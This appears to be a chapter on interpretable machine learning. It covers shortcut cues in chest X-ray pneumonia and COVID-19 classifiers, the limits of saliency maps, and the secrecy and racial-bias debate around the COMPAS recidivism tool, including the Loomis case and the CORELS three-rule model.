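Radiology staff put a small marker in the corner of an X-ray, often an L or an R, to show the side of the body. The style of marker differs between hospitals and sometimes between departments. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, half are from people with pneumonia. A round marker appears on 475 of the 500 pneumonia images, because most of those patients were in a ward that uses round markers, and on only 25 of the other 500. A model that uses only the marker classifies 950 of the 1,000 correctly, or 95%. It also scores 95% on held-out images from the same hospital, because they have the same pattern of markers. At a second hospital, round markers appear on half of the images with pneumonia and half of those without it, so the model scores 50%, the same as guessing.

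A model that used the lungs and got 85% right at both hospitals would score lower at the first hospital than the model that used the marker. Training also favours the marker, because it adjusts the network to reduce errors on the training images. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the available data but has no proper bearing on the question, is called a shortcut. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier was another shortcut.

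### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one type of network, with about seven million parameters, on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both together. They kept all the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs on held-out images were as follows:

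| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but on each hospital's images separately it did about as well as the network trained at that hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, according to the radiologists' reports, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images.

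AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the model scores the positive case higher, with ties counting as half. With those rates, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A model that gives every Mount Sinai image the same score, and every NIH image the same lower score, ranks all of these pairs correctly without using any signs of disease. It ranks the 2% of pairs that go the other way incorrectly and ties on the remaining 25%, where both images come from the same hospital. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this rule. The trained network reached 0.931 despite its modest scores within each hospital, so it must have ranked nearly all of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

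Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The network used the metal markers in the corners but could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem.

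Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model used only at Mount Sinai could use the scanner as a shortcut.

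A network's ability to recognise a hospital does not prove that a pneumonia detector makes use of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this the difference between encoding a cue and relying on it, and recommends changing the cue and watching the predictions. Zech and colleagues did something similar with their training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals:

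| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from carried no information about pneumonia, the network did equally well on X-rays from its training hospitals and on those from Indiana. As the hospital became more informative, the score at the training hospitals rose, while the Indiana score fell below that of the balanced network. A developer who chose among the five networks by their scores at the training hospitals would pick the one that did worst in Indiana.

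The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Part of the drop from 0.931 may also reflect differences between the patients, or the Mount Sinai labels, which counted cases where a radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Neither of the networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained. The drop for the network trained on both could still matter in practice. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it raised a false alarm for 29% of the people without pneumonia in the pooled test and for 77% in Indiana.

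### COVID-19 detectors that scored 0.99

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers training X-ray models had few images of infected patients. Many took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then separated the sick from the healthy perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative images from the NIH with 408 images, most of them positive, that other researchers had gathered from journal articles and websites. Their second dataset had 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They expected it to contain fewer shortcuts because both kinds of image came from the same region.

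DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first group's advantage over guessing fell by about half and the second group's by about 60%. Simpler networks showed the same kind of gap. So did networks trained on Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it unlikely that the gap arose merely because some infected people have normal-looking lungs.

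*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes similar falls in performance for three published models, all with AUCs above 0.93 on their usual test set. Such models seem to have harmed few patients, if any. CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, reported that DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors already had a laboratory test for the virus.

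### What a saliency map shows

The fall in AUC told DeGrave and colleagues that something was wrong, but not what the networks had used. To find out, they made saliency maps, which are pictures that mark the pixels with the greatest influence on a model's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel $i$ of an X-ray $x$ the score

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

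Here $f$ is the model's output and $x'$ is a comparison image drawn at random from $D$, the training images without COVID-19. The software blends the comparison image with the X-ray being explained in a random proportion $\alpha$ and measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in pixel $i$ of the blend. It multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages over many comparison images and blends.

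Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Others highlighted the L and R markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on their figures, the edges of the image or the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to test whether these features affected the predictions. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray and, for comparison, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the new marker raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. In the positive image, the predicted odds fell by a factor of almost 280, but they had started so high that the probability was still nearly 99%. Both changes were far larger than random patches usually produced.

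In another COVID-negative image, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, but the predicted probability stayed below 1%. The researchers edited only a handful of images, so the results show that the networks could respond to markers and posture, but not how often these features determined the prediction.

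The maps were a fairly good guide to which parts of an image affected the model's output. Swapping markers that the maps had not highlighted had no more effect than swapping random patches. In a separate check on 100 images, replacing the 10% of pixels with the highest scores changed the output more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

But a saliency map only gives each pixel a number. When it highlights a corner that contains only a marker, a person can guess that the model used the marker. When it highlights the lower part of a lung, the model may have responded to cloudiness from an infection, a tube inserted by a surgeon or the contrast of the image, and the map looks much the same in each case. A reader who expects to see disease will probably assume that the model detected it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this an "illusion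 of interpretability".

Maps help even less with cues that have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely used public collection, these networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness or contrast, which are properties of the whole image. They could not do so in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

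DeGrave and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse, to show what would have to change in an image. The altered images differed in how cloudy the lungs were, which is real medical evidence, but also in their markers and borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned an altered image to the opposite class, and their AUC fell from 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14. This experiment could not separate the effects of the lungs and the markers because they changed together, so the marker swaps remain the better evidence for a specific shortcut.

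### Newer models

Later networks have not solved the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several designs across public collections and finds that results on outside data depended more on which two collections were used than on the network. The design that did best on held-out NIH images caught only about one in 1,000 positive findings on another collection (a sensitivity of 0.001). AUC fell much less than the other measures. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even if a new scanner pushes every score below the alarm threshold and the model stops raising alarms.

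*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a newer type of network, which divides a picture into patches and uses components called attention heads to weight some patches more than others. In 158 of 200 NIH X-rays, one head put on average about 35 times as much weight on the corners, where the annotations are, as on the lungs. Two other networks of the same family also had heads that did this in most images. Attention alone does not establish that the final answer depended on the corners, just as a network's ability to recognise a hospital does not establish that its answer depended on the hospital.

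Models that learn from both X-rays and their written reports have an additional weakness. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that the images and the text may both reflect the habits of the hospital that produced them.

Some models also performed well on X-rays from other hospitals. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight models trained on Stanford X-rays, and they matched or outperformed radiologists on 420 NIH images. The paper suggests that larger and better training collections may explain the difference from Zech and colleagues' results. The COVID-19 model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets, with the same threshold throughout. Those AUCs are much lower than 0.99, and the model caught only about half of the infected patients, but a hospital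 could have known what to expect from it.

### The case for relying on tests

These results can be read as an argument for better testing, with transparency as optional. In both studies, the first sign of a problem was the model's AUC on data from another hospital, before anyone had drawn a saliency map.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where nobody understands the causes well, a tested result deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood, but they use both drugs because experience and trials show that they help. Doctors have sometimes harmed patients by trusting a convincing explanation. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials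 showed that the theory was false. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model merely because it is simpler can cause deaths. He would restrict each model to the exact task for which it has been shown to work, which would also rule out using hospital death records to decide which asthma patients can go home.

A trial can show that a medical AI system works without anyone having to understand its network. In breast-cancer screening, for example, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists used scores from a deep-learning system. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with the system detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

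Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, extend the argument to astronomy, where nobody can visit the object to check the picture. They argue that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, and that there is then little need to make it explainable. But they say astronomers should trust such methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results.

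Some critics go further and argue that explanations can do harm. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods give doctors false reassurance about individual decisions, and that rigorous validation is a better safeguard. Boris Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they call what people get from a post-hoc account "ersatz understanding" because the black box still makes the decision and the reader only feels better informed. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review of methods that include COVID-19 detectors, illustrates the danger. It credits models with "excellent interpretability" because their attention maps mark the diseased areas, but DeGrave and colleagues' networks also produced some maps like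 that.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations do help their users.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

The main objection to relying on tests at other hospitals is that they expose a shortcut only if it stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts keep working. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in outside images as well as in those from their own dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model can score higher in both by recognising men. Differences in posture between positive and negative patients also carried over from one dataset to the other. Shortcuts may therefore have contributed to the AUC of 0.76 on the Spanish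 images too, and a developer whose model scored 0.76 on both internal and outside images would have had no warning of them.

Zech and colleagues describe a clearer case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube. A network can learn to find the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the network may also do well on images from other hospitals. But it would miss newly arrived emergency patients who have no tube yet. These patients most need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that other researchers have found this pattern in two large public collections.

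Someone who already suspected that the model relied on tubes could expose the fault by scoring the model separately on patients without them. A saliency map that repeatedly highlights the area around tubes is a good way to raise that suspicion, and it doesn't need to be a complete or even a very faithful explanation to do so. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* recommends treating such maps as diagnostic aids and not as proof of how a model works, which fits what happened with the COVID-19 detectors.

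The objection has less force against a randomised trial like MASAI. A trial compares patients' outcomes when doctors use the model and when they don't, so the harm from a common and harmful shortcut would show up in the results, even if nobody had thought of the shortcut. The X-ray networks in the two studies had not passed such a trial. But a trial covers only the scanners and patients it included, and its average result can hide harm to a small group. A hospital that replaces its scanners cannot tell from the earlier trial whether the network depended on the old ones.

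*RoentMod*, a recent program for testing models and finding shortcuts, adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. Radiologists found the edited images realistic 93% of the time. When researchers used them to test models that detect many diseases at once, signs of one disease made the models more likely to predict another. Adding edited images to the training data removed this shortcut. The user has to choose which disease to add, so the program would not have found the reversed colours at Mount Sinai.

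## COMPAS and a three-rule model of reoffending

Courts and prisons across the United States use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to rate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime. Outsiders can't follow the model because its owner keeps it secret, whereas nobody can follow the chest X-ray networks because each has millions of parameters. Three short rules predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, so the courts could use a transparent model with little or no loss of accuracy.

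### What COMPAS is

COMPAS belongs to Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Staff answer 137 questions about a person, using the criminal file and an interview, and software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for risks such as violent reoffending. A score of 8 means that the person's raw score is higher than those of about 70% of a comparison group, not that the person has an 80% chance of committing a new crime.

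Hundreds of US jurisdictions use COMPAS for decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and managing prisoners, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026). The New Mexico jail in that study uses it to assign security levels, and staff overrode its recommendation in about 4.8% of cases. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections uses COMPAS from intake onward to assess people's risk and decide which programmes they need.

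Northpointe has published the inputs to each score but not their weights. Its guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violent score that amounts to

$$\text{score}=-w_1A-w_2F+w_3V+w_4E+w_5N,$$

where $A$ is the person's age, $F$ the age at first arrest, $V$ a measure of past violence, $E$ a measure of problems with work and education, and $N$ a measure of past failures to comply, for instance while on probation. The values of $w_1$ to $w_5$ are the secret.

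Rudin concludes from this documentation that COMPAS is a black box only because it is proprietary, and that people could interpret it if the company released it. Printing all seven million parameters of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, by contrast, would not have helped readers understand it. For COMPAS, disclosure would provide most of the missing transparency, as long as it included how the questionnaire answers combine into measures like $V$. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. Six years later, Severson still describes the weights as proprietary.

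### A defendant who could not check his score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

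Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how the company calculated it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could see the scores and could check 21 of the questions and answers behind them, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12).

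Loomis could correct a wrong answer, but neither he nor the judges could find out how much any answer affected his score. The judges accepted the guide's statement that the scores depend largely on criminal history. But in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct the scores from public records and found only a weak dependence on criminal history. The dependence looked somewhat clearer after Northpointe told them that the software counts arrests, not charges.

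The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis's lawyers thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. Nobody could settle the question, but the court approved the use of gender anyway because it makes predictions more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe submit a brief.

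The ruling bars judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and requires them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must warn that the method is secret, that some studies have questioned its treatment of minorities, and that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. The state was therefore using a model without being able to inspect how it worked or show that it was accurate for the state's own population.

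The trial judge said that the score had only reinforced his other reasons and that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without it, which reassured the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. But one of those reasons was Loomis's criminal history. If the score also depends largely on criminal history, the judge counted some of the same evidence twice, and he could not tell how much without knowing how the score weighted its inputs.

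The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place. Some other states give defendants more information. A Kansas appeals court decided that year that a defendant was entitled to see his full assessment by a different tool. Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection and stops their makers from using trade secrecy to withhold information from defendants.

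### Three rules

Rudin puts the following model forward as an alternative. It comes from data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
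- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this list. Among all the lists it can build from a set of candidate conditions, it finds the $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f).$$

The first term is the error rate, the share of the $n$ training cases for which the prediction $f(x_i)$ differs from the true outcome $y_i$. The size of a list is its number of rules (three here, since the last line is only the default), and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to offset its penalty. Suppose the best list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that reduces the error to 33.5% would raise the total to 0.375, so the program leaves it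 out. If the fourth rule reduced the error to 32%, the total would fall to 0.36 and the program would keep it.

Trying every list would take far too long, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten rules from 100 candidate conditions. CORELS avoids most of this work by ruling out many lists at once. Once a rule applies to a person, later rules are ignored for that person, so adding rules cannot correct the mistakes of the first few. If those mistakes plus the penalty for those rules already exceed the total for the best complete list so far, CORELS skips every list that starts that way. With several such shortcuts, it solved the Broward problem in under a minute. It also proves that no list it could have built has a lower total on the training data, though this does not guarantee that the rules will work well on new people.

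Rudin reports that the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of both false alarms and missed cases on the Broward data. She cites results like this when she calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Justice Abrahamson's opinion cites earlier evidence from a 2014 study, in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

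Simple models can also give probabilities, which are less crude than yes-or-no answers. Rudin shows a scoring system, also found by a program, that predicts arrest within three years of release. A man released at 22 with two previous arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for his age and one for having at least two arrests. Two points mean a risk of 73.1%. If he were 30, he would have one point and a risk of 50%.

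### COMPAS against untrained people

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people who had no expertise in criminal justice. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants, giving each person's sex, age, current charge and criminal record but not race. Online workers each read 50 descriptions and guessed who would be arrested again within two years, with 20 workers judging each defendant. Dressel and Farid also trained a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

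| Predictor | Defendants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,000 | 65.2% |
| One untrained person, on average | 1,000 | 62.1% |
| Majority vote of 20 untrained people | 1,000 | 67.0% |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 65.4% |
| Model with two inputs | 7,214 | 66.8% |

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the COMPAS risk assessment has six inputs, not 137, and that most of the questions concern people's needs. Part of the dispute is over what counts as an input, since the violent score has five inputs in the formula above, but three of them summarize up to 26 questionnaire answers. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested the two-input model on the data they used to build it, but they repeatedly trained it on 80% of the defendants and tested it on the other 20%, although all the defendants came from the same county. equivant took the nearly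 equal accuracy of the two models as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well, but it gives a court no reason to prefer the secret model.

The result for untrained people is less certain. The workers learned after every guess whether they had been right, but judges seldom get this feedback. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, they got similar results with feedback, but people did worse than the algorithms when they received none.

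### Did COMPAS use race?

The Broward data became public through an investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. Its reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

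Part of their evidence compared COMPAS's errors for black and white defendants. The overall error rate was roughly the same for both groups, but the types of error differed. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Anyone with the scores and the outcomes can calculate these figures without knowing the formula.

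Northpointe rejected the charge of bias in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a rating should mean the same thing whatever the person's race, and in the Broward data it roughly did: of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white ones were arrested again. Both sides' figures are correct. Let $p$ be the share of a group who are arrested again, $v$ the share of those rated risky who are, and $m$ the share of those arrested again whom the score had missed. Then the share of harmless people rated risky is

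$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

In these data $p$ was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if $v$ and $m had been identical for both groups, a larger share of black defendants than white defendants would have been rated risky among those who were not arrested again. An imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards of fairness when the rates of new arrests differ, and publishing the COMPAS formula would not have changed that.

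ProPublica also presented evidence about how the score worked. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a statistical model that predicts the scores from race and several other facts. With prior crimes, later crimes, age and gender held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, and 77% more likely to get a higher score for the risk of violent reoffending. Rudin regards this model as a faulty explanation of a black box.

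Rudin's general objection is that such explanations get some cases wrong and readers can't tell which. The ProPublica case raises another problem, because an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be false. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the Broward data, so a formula that includes race may reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use it. Telling a defendant that he scored high because he is black would then misdescribe the calculation, even if the formula predicted his score exactly. She suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

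Suppose, for example, that a secret model rates everyone under 21 as high risk and everyone else as low. An investigator who doesn't know this sorts defendants into broad age bands, including "under 25". In that band, 60% of the black defendants and 40% of the white defendants are under 21. The investigator finds that black defendants in this band are 1.5 times as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk, and wrongly concludes that the model uses race.

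Rudin and colleagues think something similar happened with COMPAS. If the formula in the guide were right, the lowest score at each age should fall along a straight line. For the general score, they instead found a bent line that drops by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. They fault ProPublica for assuming a straight line, though ProPublica's published code sorted people into three age bands, which is also a rough approximation. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the score. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506, so they suggest that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

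This is also a reconstruction from outside. Rudin and colleagues did not have the answers to the 22 questions on work, education and drug use, and they accept that only the company, Northpointe, could verify their conclusions. Some of those questions, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, could stand in for race or poverty. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description, but Rudin and colleagues point out that it was printed as an equation, and that reporters or court staff could easily have taken it literally.

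ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers the company's criticisms and argues, for instance, that Northpointe smoothed its curves in a way that made the differences between black and white defendants look smaller. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. The unequal error rates do not depend on the disputed statistical model, but they don't establish that COMPAS uses race, since Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age is just as "unfair" by the same measure.

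Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies only to explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. A true statement about part of a model can still be very useful. For example, COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is. One man in the Broward data who was charged with kidnapping and had no prior crimes received the lowest possible score. A judge who knows that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the charge can allow for it without seeing the formula, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

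### Mistakes on the form

Secrecy also makes it harder to correct errors in the data. Rudin puts the number of entries behind COMPAS at more than 130 and imagines that staff get 1% of entries wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73.$$

Assuming each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain a mistake. Most entries don't affect any one score, though. The violent score uses at most 26 answers, so at most 23% of forms would have a mistake in an answer relevant to it. The CORELS rules use only age, sex and prior offences, and about 3% of cases would have a mistake in one of those three facts. Many mistakes would not change the score enough to matter.

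Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. With the CORELS rules, he could have worked out in seconds whether the error mattered. If a clerk types four prior offences for a 30-year-old who has three, the prediction changes from no arrest to arrest, but typing two would not change it.

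Errors in a person's favour are also hard to find. Rudin and colleagues identified several people in Broward County with long or serious criminal records and very low scores. One man with a history that included cocaine trafficking and battery of a pregnant woman scored 1. They suspect that staff entered the wrong data or left some out, but without the formula they can't rule out that the score is what the company intended.

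A transparent model does not prevent typing errors. In California, someone entered far too low a value for a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The system recommended his release, and he killed a bystander before his trial. Although the scoring formula was public, nobody recalculated the score in time.

### Arguments for keeping the formula secret

Companies say they need secrecy to recover the cost of developing a model. Rudin and colleagues accept that COMPAS took years of work and that some protection would be reasonable if courts depended on it, but they reply that academics have built equally accurate models and given them away. Another argument for secrecy is that people would game a published formula. Defendants can't change their age or past arrests, but they could lie in an interview about drugs or work. That is a better reason to leave such questions out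 than to hide how much they count.

Northpointe also points out that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answer that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. European law gives people some right to an explanation, but Rudin wants a stricter rule that would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. COMPAS would fail this rule on the Broward evidence. Rudin's milder proposal would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

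### What reading the rules cannot fix

A readable model can be unfair. The CORELS list predicts that a 20-year-old man with a clean record will be arrested, and that a woman of the same age with the same record will not. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the list, but say its advantage is that people can criticise it. They can see that sex matters only for people aged 18 to 20 with no more than three prior offences, whereas the judges in Loomis's case never learned how COMPAS used sex. People who object to the rule can remove sex from the data, run the program again and see how much accuracy they lose. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, show a small decision tree for the same kind of prediction that uses juvenile crimes instead of sex. Choosing between the two models still requires a judgement about which facts a court should hold against someone.

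Reading the rules also does not reveal errors in the records behind them. All of these models learn from arrests, and an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person. Imagine two districts with 1,000 residents each, 300 of whom commit a crime. If the police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, the records will contain 150 arrests from the first and 75 from the second. A model that rates residents of the first district as twice as risky will look accurate on held-out data, because the same police produced those records too. Prior offences are a flawed input for the same reason. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions would be a better measure but did not have complete data on them. Convictions would still miss people the police never caught.

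Finally, the models are equally accurate, but neither is very accurate. In Broward County, predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for 55% of people, while COMPAS and the two-input model are right for about 66%. Angwin and colleagues found that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so. A judge who replaced COMPAS with a model that fits on an index card would know exactly why it made each prediction, but about a third of the predictions would still be wrong.

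## The 2018 credit-scoring contest and the accuracy cost of transparency

Three short rules predicted new arrests in Broward County about as well as COMPAS did, although many researchers and companies believe that the most accurate models have to be opaque. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that bears on this belief. It asked for explanations, and one team responded with a model that people could read for themselves. The contest and the later comparisons below mostly concern tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per fact.

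### Where the belief came from

The best-known statement of the belief that transparency reduces accuracy is the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 paper, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests, which combine many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In his own tests, the size of the forests' advantage varied. On a task of recognising printed letters, a forest got 3.4% of cases wrong and a single tree 12.4%. On a set of diabetes records, the error rates were nearly the same, at 24.2% and 25.3%.

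When the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it used a chart to illustrate the idea that more accurate models are harder to explain. The chart places neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. Rudin points out that the axes have no units and the points come from no particular dataset. She also doubts that anyone could draw a fair version. Comparing a tree-building program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would measure 34 years of progress along with any accuracy lost to transparency.

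### What FICO asked for

FICO announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April 2018, with partners including Berkeley, Oxford and MIT (FICO, 2018). Contestants received about 10,000 real applications from US homeowners for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each application had 23 inputs from credit records, such as the share of accounts on which the person had never paid late. The models had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half the borrowers did, so a model that gave the same answer for everyone would be right about half the time.

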